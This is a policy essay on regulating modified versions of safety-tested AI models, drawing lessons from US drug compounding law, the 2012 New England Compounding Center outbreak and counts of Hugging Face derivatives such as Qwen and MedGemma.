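# Overseeing modified versions of safety-evaluated AI models: lessons from drug compounding

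## What a modified version of a vetted model is

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is essentially a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units and determine what the model produces in response to an input. A modified version, or derivative, is a model made by changing another model, called the original model, through further training or other means. The original developer is the organization that trained the original model. A modifier is anyone who changes a model that another party developed.

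Developers of leading models test them for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before release. Modifiers change these models after release, and the original developer often doesn't know who they are. Anyone who wants to rely on the developer's tests therefore has to find out whether and how the model has been changed since.

### Training and vetting

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. The first and most expensive is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, which follows, developers train the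 model on examples of good answers, then reward the outputs they want and penalize the ones they don't.

Safety training happens in this second stage. A developer might, for instance, reward the model for refusing to help with a chemical weapon. Developers also add filters, separate programs that block harmful requests or answers, to the finished model. Trained refusals and filters are both called safeguards. When a model changes hands, the trained refusals go with it because they are stored in the weights, which a modifier's training will adjust. The filters stay on the developer's servers, so the model has none unless somebody rebuilds them.

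A vetted model is one that someone, usually its developer, tested for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before release. Outside evaluators sometimes help, and a model can be vetted without government approval. Developers may add safeguards because of the results. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies did so for new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

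Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* documents a more everyday case. MedGemma is a model for medical text and images. Several internal teams "red-teamed" it, deliberately searching for inputs that produce harmful outputs in areas such as child safety and medical misinformation. Staff outside the development team then ran a further evaluation to inform the release decision, and kept their prompts from the developers so that nobody could train the model to do well on them. Google ran all of these tests with safety filters off, so the results describe the weights alone. Google lists the use of mainly English prompts as a limitation.

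### Ways of changing a model

| Modification | What the modifier does | Do the weights change? | Can the original developer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trains the finished model further on a smaller set of data, adjusting all its weights | Yes | Yes on its own service; no on downloaded weights |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on that works alongside the original weights | The original file stays as it was, but the model computes with different values | As for full fine-tuning |
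| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them | Yes, without any training | No, since the modifier works on downloaded files |
| Compression | Stores each weight less precisely, or removes some | Yes, usually without training | No, if the modifier works on downloaded files |
| Distillation | Trains a second model on the outputs of the first | Only those of the second model | It sees requests to its own service, though perhaps not their purpose |
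| Tools and instructions | Gives the model standing instructions, or connects it to search engines, databases or other software | No | It sees what passes through its own service, and little of the software around it |

Full fine-tuning works well but is costly in computing power and needs a lot of labelled data, as the review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* notes. Adapters are the cheaper route. The commonest kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, appears in *An Edge–Cloud Collaborative ECG-Assisted Diagnostic System Leveraging Cross-Lead Knowledge Distillation*, which describes a system for reporting on heart recordings. Take one grid of original weights, W₀, with d rows and k columns. The modifier freezes it and trains two thin grids, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where r is a small number. The model then computes with

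W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many. The modifier can publish B and A as a small separate file, or add BA to W₀ and publish a complete new model. The two versions behave the same, but a legal definition based only on whether the original weights had changed would classify them differently.

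The heart-recording project also used compression. The team took Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion weights, and loaded it with 4 bits per weight so that it would run on a single consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. At the more usual 16 bits, the weights alone would have filled the card. The team then fitted adapters to the compressed model, so the product combined two kinds of modification. Neither compression by rounding nor merging by averaging involves training, so a rule that counts training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) would count zero for both.

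Distillation is an ordinary commercial technique. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* explains how to collect a large model's best answers and train a smaller, cheaper model on them until it performs similarly on one task. The small model learns from whatever examples the customer picked, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will refuse the requests the large model refuses.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts tools and instructions as modifications. It cites work by Davidson and colleagues, who studied inexpensive improvements to finished models, from fine-tuning to software that lets a model act as an autonomous agent. Most of these improvements raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. The fact that a model's weights haven't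 changed is therefore poor evidence that its capabilities are the same.

### Paid services and downloaded weights

How much the original developer can see depends mostly on how the modifier obtained the model. On OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts and answers. OpenAI runs the training, updates the weights and gives the customer an identifier for using the new version over the internet. Before the new version can be used, OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud, also screens the customer's training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity.

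These checks are useful, but they are narrower than the vetting of a leading model. None of OpenAI's 13 categories is specifically for biological, chemical or cyber capabilities, and the company tells customers to run their own evaluations.

A developer that hosts the modified versions can also withdraw them. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions on January 14, 2027. It is also closing its fine-tuning service, which stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop letting existing customers start training jobs on January 6, 2027. Other monitored services remain, and Tessl, a software vendor, points to cloud platforms that offer fine-tuning of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. But some of OpenAI's former customers may well switch to downloaded weights, which they can modify without anyone having to run checks.

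Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People who modify them train on their own or rented hardware and need not tell anyone. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights after release. A host (a platform that stores, distributes or runs models made by others) can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but copies elsewhere remain. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected model but cannot make people switch to it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight models on prominent benchmarks.

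### One clinic's model

Suppose a clinic in Portugal wants a model that turns doctors' rough notes into structured ones, and it starts with MedGemma, a real model. Google, the original developer, trained a general model called Gemma 3, then trained it further on medical text and images to make MedGemma. The clinic is therefore starting with a model that has already been modified, although Google made both versions and tested MedGemma before releasing it.

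Google publishes MedGemma's weights on Hugging Face, the best-known host. The licence allows commercial use but rules out direct diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications*. An engineer at the clinic downloads the file, trains an adapter on a few thousand of the clinic's own notes and installs the modified model on a server in the building. This makes the clinic a modifier. Its doctors are the users, and its patients don't use the model but bear the consequences of any error. Google may see only that the file was downloaded one more time.

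The chain can easily grow longer. The clinic might upload its adapter to Hugging Face, where a software firm finds it, merges it with another and sells the product to fifty other clinics under a new name. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) reports millions of downloads of MedGemma and hundreds of community-built variants on Hugging Face. Google knows some modifiers well, such as Qmed Asia, which adapted the model into a conversational guide to Malaysia's more than 150 clinical practice guidelines. Other modifiers start from a version that is already a derivative. For example, *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* tested MediPhi, a clinical derivative of a small model called Phi-3.5.

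### Why the original evaluation may not carry over

An evaluation describes how one set of weights behaves in one configuration on one set of prompts. Google tested MedGemma as released, without filters and mostly on English prompts. The clinic's version has different weights and receives Portuguese prompts. It may match the released model in every respect that matters, but no one can know that without testing it or having good reason to think the change was harmless.

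Modifying a model can change it in unintended ways. When Google turned the smallest Gemma 3 model in the comparison into MedGemma 4B, the score on a test of grading eye disease from photographs rose from 14.4 to 64.9, but the score on questions about patient records fell from 70.9 to 67.6. Google knows about the drop because it ran the test again. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* describes a worse case. The researchers gave a Llama 2 model additional training on text from their field, then fine-tuned it to write therapy notes. The resulting model did worse than the original Llama 2, writing notes that were too short, left out important details and often misrepresented what the therapist had written.

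Besides these losses of quality, modification can weaken safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data did this. A successful modification can also make a model more dangerous, since a model that gets better at finding software flaws for a security firm also becomes more useful to someone breaking into networks. Some modifiers intend harm and train the model to stop refusing, which is much easier when they have the model's weights.

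Neither the modifier nor the original developer is well placed to notice problems. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier may know little about how the underlying model was made, while the original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make.

### What customization is for

A regime could remove the problem by forbidding modification, but the medical examples show that this would also prevent useful improvements. Google tells developers not to use MedGemma without validating, adapting or meaningfully modifying it for their purpose, so the vetted version is closer to a raw material than to a finished product. The gains from further work can be large. The Decoder reports that fine-tuning raised MedGemma's score on one task, classifying tissue samples, from 32.8 to 94.5.

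Hospitals elsewhere have had similar experiences. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compares ways of drafting discharge notes in German, using records from a Swiss hospital. A fine-tuned model of moderate size, running locally, outperformed larger models that had not been fine-tuned. The physicians who graded the notes often disagreed with one another, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the other measures also favored the fine-tuned model. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, a study of records from South Asia, warns against assuming that medical models trained only on public data will work in a new clinic, and reports that fine-tuning on a modest number of local notes helped.

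Golden and Pilgrim (2025) mention in *MedGemma* that open weights let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines, and that a downloaded model stays the same from month to month, whereas a developer may alter a model it serves over the internet. Outside medicine, Bengio and colleagues cite adaptation to minority languages and legal drafting. Original developers are unlikely to do much of this work themselves because, as Williams and colleagues argue, they lack the capacity and the knowledge of each field. Some modifiers also make models safer by finding and fixing flaws.

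### The comparison with compounded drugs

Drug regulators have long faced a similar problem. *Human Drug Compounding*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines compounding as a pharmacist or physician combining, mixing or altering ingredients to make a medication for an individual patient. The FDA's examples are a child who cannot swallow a tablet and needs a liquid, and a patient who is allergic to a dye in the approved product. The agency does not review compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness or quality before they reach patients. Compounding usually serves a real need, but in 2012 contaminated drugs from one Massachusetts pharmacy led to more than 750 infections and more than 60 deaths, according to the FDA's *Compounding Laws and Policies*, and Congress changed the law the following year. Williams and colleagues compare modified models with generic drugs instead, but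 generics go through their own approval process, while compounded drugs and most modified models do not. The parallel with compounding is also imperfect. A government agency approves the standard drug, while the company that built the original model usually vets it. A pharmacy also has to prepare every dose it sells, while a model file costs almost nothing to copy.

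## How the United States came to regulate compounded drugs

The arrangement that failed in 2012 dated from 1938, when Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The act required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. Since 1962 they have also had to show that the drug works. States continued to regulate pharmacies; they license pharmacists and treat compounding as part of pharmacists' work. Federal officials generally did not intervene because compounding was small in scale and served individual patients, according to the National Academies' *Regulatory Framework for Compounded Preparations*.

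The law did not fully match this division of labour. Under the 1938 act a compounded drug is a "new drug", and new drugs need FDA approval. No pharmacist could go through that process for one child's liquid medicine. The application fee alone was at least $979,400 in fiscal year 2013, according to *Drug Compounding* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. So the FDA did not enforce the requirement, and pharmacists compounded drugs without any clear right to do so.

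### Drawing the line by policy and then by statute

By the late 1980s compounding had become a large industry. The National Academies describe facilities that copied approved drugs and sold them widely across state lines, as manufacturers do, but without meeting manufacturing standards or seeking approval. These facilities obtained state pharmacy licences to avoid registering with the FDA as manufacturers, and shipped drugs without prescriptions for particular patients.

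The FDA responded in 1992 with a compliance policy guide on when it would use its powers. It would continue to leave traditional compounding to the states, but it might treat a pharmacy as a manufacturer if the pharmacy made "inordinate amounts" of drugs, copied approved products or solicited business for specific drugs. The guide listed nine such factors, most of which required judgement. A federal appeals court sided with the agency, but pharmacists objected strongly and the FDA seldom enforced the guide.

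In 1997 Congress turned much of the guide into law as section 503A. A compounded drug that met the section's conditions no longer needed FDA approval, labelling with full directions for use, or production under federal manufacturing standards. A licensed pharmacist or physician had to prepare the drug for an identified patient with a valid prescription, or in limited quantities before receiving a prescription if past orders made one likely. The section restricted ingredients and barred pharmacies from regularly making drugs that were essentially copies of those already on the market. A pharmacy could send no more than 5 percent of its prescription orders out of state unless its state had signed an agreement with the FDA. It also could not advertise or solicit prescriptions for particular compounded drugs.

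Pharmacies were therefore subject to full regulation unless they met the conditions. Some of those conditions depended on documents that the FDA had not yet written. The agency proposed a list of permitted ingredients in January 1999 but, after the court rulings described below, never issued the final version. The standard agreement with the states was still a draft in 2018, more than twenty years after the act.

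### Western States and the split between the courts

Seven pharmacies challenged the advertising limits as a violation of free speech. *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center (2002)*, a teaching summary from Oklahoma State University, explains that Congress had imposed the limits because the FDA feared that some pharmacies were manufacturing on a large scale under the guise of compounding. Congress treated advertising as a convenient sign of large-scale production. A federal court in Nevada struck down the limits in 1999 but left the rest of section 503A standing. In 2001 the appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, struck down the whole section, reasoning that Congress would not have passed it without the advertising limits.

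The case ended in 2002, when the Supreme Court struck down the advertising limits by five votes to four in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center*. The dissenters worried that advertisements would mislead patients about the risks of compounded drugs. According to the lawyers Kahan and Shapiro, the majority answered that a warning label on each drug would restrict speech far less. Neither side had appealed the ruling on the rest of the section, so the Court did not decide whether those provisions remained in force.

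The FDA concluded that all of section 503A was void and issued a new, non-binding guide a month later. Ten pharmacies sued in Texas, and in 2008 the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that compounded drugs are new drugs and, contrary to the Ninth Circuit, that everything in section 503A except the advertising limits was valid. From 2008 to 2013 the FDA worked under three sets of rules, which GAO mapped.

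| Location of the pharmacy | Standing of section 503A | What the FDA applied |
|---|---|---|
| Nine western states, including California | Void | The 2002 guide |
| Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas | Valid, apart from the advertising limits | The conditions in section 503A |
| The rest of the country | No appeals ruling | Both |

Compounders made use of the confusion. Between 2002 and 2012 the FDA needed 25 warrants for inspections across all the industries it regulates, and 11 of them were for drug compounders. The law exempted a pharmacy's records from federal inspection if the pharmacy obeyed local law and sold drugs only in the ordinary course of retail business. An inspector would often have needed to see those records to find out whether the pharmacy qualified for the exemption.

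The FDA also had no list of compounders, because the same kind of pharmacy was exempt from registration. A trade association estimated in 2013 that 26,000 community pharmacies did some compounding, about 7,500 specialized in it, and about 3,000 of those made sterile products such as injections, where contamination is most dangerous. Some compounders voluntarily registered as manufacturers and then advertised themselves as "FDA-registered". Registering did not subject them to manufacturing standards or routine inspection. But some states assumed that the FDA was overseeing these firms and did not oversee them, so registration reduced the oversight those firms received.

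### What inspectors knew about the New England Compounding Center

The pharmacy behind the 2012 outbreak was the New England Compounding Center in Framingham, Massachusetts. Complaints about it date back to April 1999, eleven months after the state licensed it, according to a staff memorandum for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on “The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak”* (2012). The Massachusetts pharmacy board investigated at least twelve complaints over the following years.

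In March 2002 the FDA received reports of patients who had reacted badly to one of the company's steroid injections. Federal and state inspectors visited in April. Barry Cadden, the owner and chief pharmacist, cooperated on the first day, but on the second he disputed the FDA's authority and stopped handing over records. The inspectors wrote that limits on their jurisdiction had kept them from resolving the matter.

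That July, two patients at a hospital in Rochester, New York, developed meningitis-like symptoms after injections of methylprednisolone acetate, the steroid that would cause the outbreak ten years later. Both recovered. An FDA laboratory found bacteria in four of 14 vials from another lot of the company's product. Cadden told inspectors that he had already recalled the drug, received 500 to 600 vials back, and tested one of them.

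On February 5, 2003, federal and state officials met to agree on a strategy. They discussed whether the company was a manufacturer, which would make it the FDA's responsibility, or a compounder, which would make it the state's. They settled on compounder and left enforcement to Massachusetts, although the FDA warned of "serious public health consequences" if the company did not improve. They knew that the same steroid from a compounder in South Carolina had recently caused a fungal meningitis outbreak in which two people died. The FDA's lead investigator and her supervisor wanted a tougher response. They recommended halting production until the company could show that it made drugs dependably, and seeking a court order if the state would not act.

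The state found the company in compliance in 2003 and 2004. Its investigator still recommended a formal reprimand because of the company's history, and in 2006 the board and the company signed a consent agreement. The FDA inspected the company again in 2004 but did not send a warning letter until December 2006. The company rejected many of the charges within weeks. In October 2008 the FDA still had not replied, and the head of its New England office asked headquarters whether the lack of a reply would hinder further action. These exchanges appear in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2015), the record of an April 2013 hearing. In 2011 Colorado ordered the company to stop shipping drugs there without individual prescriptions. The same year the FDA suspended its proactive inspections of compounders until three to six months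 after it finished a new guide. It first hoped to publish the guide by December 2011, and later hoped to clear it internally by September 2012.

That month, doctors in Tennessee began to see patients with fungal meningitis. The company had shipped 17,676 doses from three suspect lots to 23 states, and more than 14,000 people had received an injection. It had shipped two of the lots before it received the sterility test results. FDA inspectors saw greenish-black matter in 83 of the 321 vials in one bin, and all 50 vials that they sent to a laboratory were contaminated. The company's own monitoring had found excessive bacteria and mould in its clean rooms since January. By July 2013 GAO had counted 749 illnesses and 61 deaths, and the toll later rose to more than 750 illnesses and 64 deaths.

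### Whether the law or the regulator failed

Members of Congress disagreed about the cause. Tim Murphy, who chaired the 2013 hearing, pointed out that the FDA had carried out a wave of inspections since the outbreak without any change in the law. He thought the agency had always had the authority and had chosen not to use it. Henry Waxman, for the minority, blamed a statute that the courts had left "in tatters".

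Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA commissioner, conceded part of Murphy's case, testifying that the agency should have applied its powers more aggressively and had been "far too cautious because of fears of litigation". Her adviser John Taylor explained that officials expected to lose some cases, and that each loss could have reduced their authority further. Many officials had also been afraid to ask Congress for a clearer law, because the industry might have secured a weaker one.

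The 2003 record supports Murphy. Nothing in it suggests that the law compelled officials to classify the company as a compounder, and the staff who knew the company best recommended going to court if the state did nothing. But the unclear boundary made delay easy to justify at every step. Each regulator had a reason to wait for the other, and the FDA's lawyers had to work out which law applied before they could approve a letter. The problem persisted even after 64 deaths. In 2013 the FDA needed warrants to inspect two of the 31 compounding pharmacies in its surveillance campaign.

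### The two tiers of the 2013 act

Before Congress acted, the FDA proposed a new category between pharmacies and manufacturers. It would have covered anyone who made sterile drugs before receiving a prescription, or without one, and shipped them across state lines. Some pharmacy organizations thought a middle category would only add confusion. They wanted a single, clear boundary at which oversight passed from the states to the FDA.

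The Drug Quality and Security Act of November 2013 created the middle category but made it voluntary. The act removed the advertising limits from section 503A, which ended the dispute over whether the rest of the section was valid. Traditional compounding pharmacies stayed under that section, supervised mainly by the states. A new section, 503B, allowed compounders to register as outsourcing facilities. These facilities can make drugs without individual prescriptions and ship them to any state, but they must accept federal inspection and meet federal manufacturing standards. A business that makes drugs in bulk without registering has no exemption, so the entire 1938 act applies to it. This gives it a strong reason to register if it expects the FDA to find it.

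The main test for the lower tier is whether a prescription exists for a named patient. An inspector can check that more easily than whether an amount is "inordinate". But companies can still cheat. The New England company had collected lists of patients' names from clinics to make bulk orders look like prescriptions.

### Why compounding is a closer match than drug approval

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" are usually modeled on drug approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what such a system needs to work. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further. This works for new drugs because several conditions hold. The product is a particular molecule, so the regulator can identify it. The regulator can also identify the firms, partly because they need patents. Scientists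 know many of the ways drugs cause harm, such as liver damage, and can measure them. The regulator can see that a firm is developing and testing a drug, because trials require registration and take place in hospitals. And the industry is small enough to watch.

Even under these conditions, the information is incomplete. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.

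They judge that leading AI models meet the conditions less well, although this could change. Modified models meet them even less well. So many kinds of change can alter a model's risks that it is hard to say when a modified model is a new product that needs its own review. The variety of changes also makes it hard to learn from accidents. A regulator can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but a report about one modified model may not apply to the next. The original developers are mostly well known, but the organizations that adapt and deploy their models are harder to observe and often have less expertise, less money and less information about how the models work.

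Carpenter and Ezell outline several ways a regulator could end up with incomplete information. In one, the regulator has full information about the original model and makes a sound decision, but never sees the modified version someone builds from it.

Compounding fails most of the same conditions, so it is a better guide to modified models than drug approval is. A liquid made for one child may be a one-off product. The FDA did not know who most of the compounders were. The New England company commissioned its own sterility tests and chose how many vials to send. Drug approval also gives the regulator leverage over companies, because a firm that wants its next drug approved has reason to behave well now. A compounder has no approval to seek, and neither does the clinic in Portugal that fine-tunes MedGemma. Congress set rules for who may make compounded drugs, from which ingredients and for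 whom, rather than requiring approval of each product. It also put the makers with the widest reach under federal inspection. That approach could work for products too numerous and varied to approve one at a time.

The unseen-version scenario fits the thousands of pharmacies that were on no federal list, but it does not fit the New England company, which FDA staff had inspected three times by 2004. They had enough information to act, but it was not settled whose job that was. An AI regulator with a perfect register of modified versions could fail in the same way if the law left it unclear whether the original developer, the modifier or the host had to fix a dangerous version.

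### Where drugs and models differ

American compounding law depends heavily on drug approval. Its two tiers are conditional exemptions from approval, and a compounder that breaks the conditions is selling an unapproved drug. AI developers mostly vet their own models. Where no government has to approve the original model, there is no approval requirement from which to exempt modified versions, so a regime would have to impose duties on modifiers directly or derive them from duties on original developers. A developer's evaluation is also a less firm baseline than FDA approval, which covers a defined product and rests on trials the agency has reviewed, because the developer largely decides for itself what to test. The lack of required approval weakens the lesson from compounding more than any other difference, because the American system relies mainly on conditional exemptions.

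The lower tier also depends on institutions that AI lacks. A traditional compounding pharmacy holds a licence that the state can revoke and has a written standard for sterile work, and a doctor decides that the patient needs the product. States do supervise pharmacies, though unevenly, and some boards inspect only after a complaint. People who modify AI models generally need no licence, and no professional has to approve their work. If an AI regime exempted small modifiers as section 503A exempts pharmacies, there might be no other regulator to oversee them.

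Compounders also differ from AI modifiers in that they often start from bulk ingredients, the active chemical in raw form, rather than the approved product. The approved drug's trials can provide some evidence about the chemical but none about whether a pharmacy's vial is sterile, and the drug's manufacturer plays no part in the compounding. A modifier usually starts from the vetted model itself, and much of the model's behaviour may survive the change. The original evaluation could therefore be more useful to the modified model's users than a drug company's trials are to a compounder's patient. It is also more reasonable to give continuing duties to the model's original developer than to the drug's manufacturer. The history of compounding offers little help with either point. A flaw in an original model can also pass into every version built on it, whereas the mould in Framingham affected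 only one company's products. That strengthens the case for tracking which versions descend from which model.

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing. This makes testing easier, because every exact copy has the same weights, while each batch of an injectable drug can go wrong separately. But it also means a model can reach many people without its maker growing. An observer could see the New England company grow. It had eight employees when inspectors first came in 2002, and by October it had doubled its floor space and planned to sell in all 50 states. One person with a rented computer can publish a modified model that reaches more people than the company ever did, so the size of the maker is a poor guide to how much harm a version could do.

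AI models are also harder to recall than drugs. The company handed over a list of every facility that had received the suspect lots and recalled them the day after the FDA learned of the problem, but nobody has such a list for a downloaded model. The FDA had ten years of warnings and could still have prevented the harm at any point before the last shipment, whereas the chance to prevent wide distribution of a model with open weights may end on the day of release. Both differences strengthen the argument for checking high-risk versions before they spread.

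Some modifiers intend harm, and the comparison with drug compounding does not hold for them. The New England company was reckless, but it wanted to keep its licence and go on selling to hospitals. Registration, inspection and the threat of losing an exemption work on people with such interests. They do little against someone who removes a model's safeguards to write malware and does not want official recognition. A middle tier modelled on section 503B would therefore mainly catch careless modifiers. For malicious ones, a regime needs other tools, such as the original developer's decision about whether to release the weights, action by hosts, and criminal law.

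Finally, a contaminated drug injures the person who takes it, and that person's doctor has records. In 2012 Tennessee officials linked six patients at one Nashville clinic to one product within days of the first report. But the victim of a modified AI model may never have used it. A company whose network an attacker breaks into with the model's help may not learn that a model was involved, let alone which version. This strengthens the case for oversight, because the victims did not choose to take the risk. It also rules out some milder remedies, such as warning labels, which the Supreme Court thought could protect patients from misleading advertisements for compounded drugs. A label on a modified model can inform its users but can't protect the people they harm.

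## Counting modified versions and finding who makes them

Before 2013 the FDA had no list of the pharmacies it was concerned about. An AI regulator would start with better records, at least for published models. On Hugging Face, anyone can look up a model's licence, its downloads, the account that uploaded it and, if the uploader filled in the field, the model it came from. Public bodies can collect these records in bulk. *Hugging Face*, a methodological note from the OECD, describes how the organization already does so through a public interface.

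### Family trees built from declared parents

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to study 1.86 million models. An uploader can tag a new model with the name of its parent and the kind of change: fine-tuning, an adapter, compression or a merge. The researchers used these tags to link models into family trees. In one small tree, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations. Its 18 children are 13 compressed copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

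Many trees are broad and shallow like this one, but some are nearly 40 generations deep. At that depth, anyone relying on the original developer's tests has to assume that almost 40 successive changes were harmless.

Modified models tend to have less documentation than the models they derive from. A model card is the page where a maker describes a model's purpose, performance and risks. About a third of all models have no card. Where both parent and derivative have one, the parent's is on average about twice as long. About 30 percent of derivatives have cards with wording that indicates automatic generation. A short card may be adequate for a compressed copy, but for a fine-tuned model it may leave out the training data and any safety tests.

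Licences also change when models are modified. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent–child pairs and found a different licence in about 15 percent of them. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, and the new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google's licence for Gemma, the family from which it built MedGemma, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. Apache 2.0 and MIT have no such conditions. Some licence changes may breach the parent's terms. An original developer therefore can't rely on a licence to keep safety conditions attached to later versions, and a user who reads only the latest licence may never learn that there were any.

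### Which versions people download

Most uploads attract very little use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, worked from Hugging Face's internal download logs for June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 in total. That left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6 percent of downloads. They then took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 models in all, which accounted for 49.6 percent. (Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6 percent to just 200 models, apparently by misreading this method.)

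Paid annotators looked up how these 2,875 models were built, so this part of the study doesn't depend on uploaders' tags. Fine-tuned models received 21 percent of the downloads, models with further pre-training 16 percent, and compressed models 4 percent, which together make about two-fifths. Models modified at least twice received 7 percent, but that figure is rough, because the paper's shares for particular second-round methods add up to more. Compressed models' share of downloads rose from 3.8 percent in 2024 to 12.2 percent in 2025. The annotators' definition of a derived model includes developers' modifications of their own models, such as Google's MedGemma, so outsiders made only some of these versions.

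Modified versions come from both individuals and organizations. Models from individuals with no declared affiliation rose from 17 to 39 percent of downloads. Three organizations that mainly repackage other developers' models, for example by compressing them to run on a laptop, received more than 22 percent of recent downloads. A regulator could still reach most of the use through a fairly small number of accounts. In a separate analysis, Hugging Face found that 50 accounts, including those of original developers, received 80 percent of all downloads.

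### How the number falls when one counts downloads

Hugging Face held 2.96 million public models by August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* gives the same totals. Of these models, 85.6 percent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and the top 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the most derivatives, at 151,448. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that 180 to 210 new ones appear each day.

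Suppose a regulator has to check Qwen derivatives, each check takes one working day, and an inspector works 200 days a year. Suppose also that downloads of these derivatives are as concentrated as downloads across the whole platform, though nobody has published figures to confirm this.

| What the regulator checks | All models on Hugging Face | Qwen derivatives | Inspector-years for the Qwen derivatives |
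|---|---|---|---|
| Every upload | 2,960,000 | 151,448 | 757 |
| Models with at least 200 downloads | about 426,000 | about 21,800 | 109 |
| The top 1.5 percent by downloads | about 44,400 | about 2,270 | 11 |

The last row would still cover about 99 percent of downloads and would grow by about three models a day. Eleven inspectors could clear the backlog in a year.

The middle row is much less certain. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in 2025, while the 2026 figures imply half as many. A model's lifetime download total can't fall, so unless owners deleted hundreds of thousands of models, the two analyses count downloads differently. At the 2025 rate, about 69,000 Qwen derivatives would have at least 200 downloads, instead of 21,800. A law that used a download threshold would have to specify how downloads are counted.

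Download counts are also a poor measure of danger. One small model that helps search engines match sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. No model published in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. A list ranked only by downloads would consist mostly of old, weak models. A better method would be to select original models by capability and then use downloads to decide which of their derivatives to check first.

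Even then, the count comes late. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so much of the copying may be over before a version crosses a threshold. A version with its safeguards removed can also do serious harm with very few downloads, especially if people keep re-uploading it under new names.

### What the counts leave out

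Family trees contain only the parents that uploaders declare. The licence comparison includes only 320,065 pairs, compared with 1.86 million models. The remaining models include both originals and modified versions whose makers left the parent field blank, and the tags alone don't show which are which. Comparing models' weights can sometimes identify an undeclared parent.

Public counts leave out private versions, such as the Portuguese clinic's, even though a hospital chain could use one on thousands of patients. They also leave out versions inside paid services, but a regulator could ask the company that runs the service, which knows exactly how many there are and who ordered them.

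Duplicates, however, inflate the count. Hugging Face holds 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. The AI Wire notes that Qwen's own team published only 54 of them. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so there are about 60 conversions per model. Many of these are probably the same weights rounded in slightly different ways, so a regulator could test a few conversions of each model instead of treating every file as a new model.

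As a result, totals for the same model family differ widely. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, about twice Hugging Face's figure.

### What pharmacy regulators could count

Pharmacy regulators had much less data. In 2016 GAO surveyed pharmacy regulators in the states and territories, and 50 of 54 replied. Half of those that replied collected data on how many pharmacies compounded sterile drugs. The numbers for 2015 ranged from 31 in Nevada to 1,024 in California, but adding them up would not give a national total because the same pharmacy could appear on more than one state's list. Wyoming, for example, listed 146 pharmacies, 141 of them in other states.

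Only one state collected data on volume. Its pharmacies reported filling 708,142 prescriptions for sterile compounded drugs in 2015, a figure the state could not verify. Officials in three other states doubted that such data would be worth the cost, and the Texas official did not know what the board would do with the data. Their concern about cost is reasonable, but volume was what distinguished a pharmacy from a manufacturer operating as one, so a regulator who counts only pharmacies cannot tell which of them has started shipping thousands of vials.

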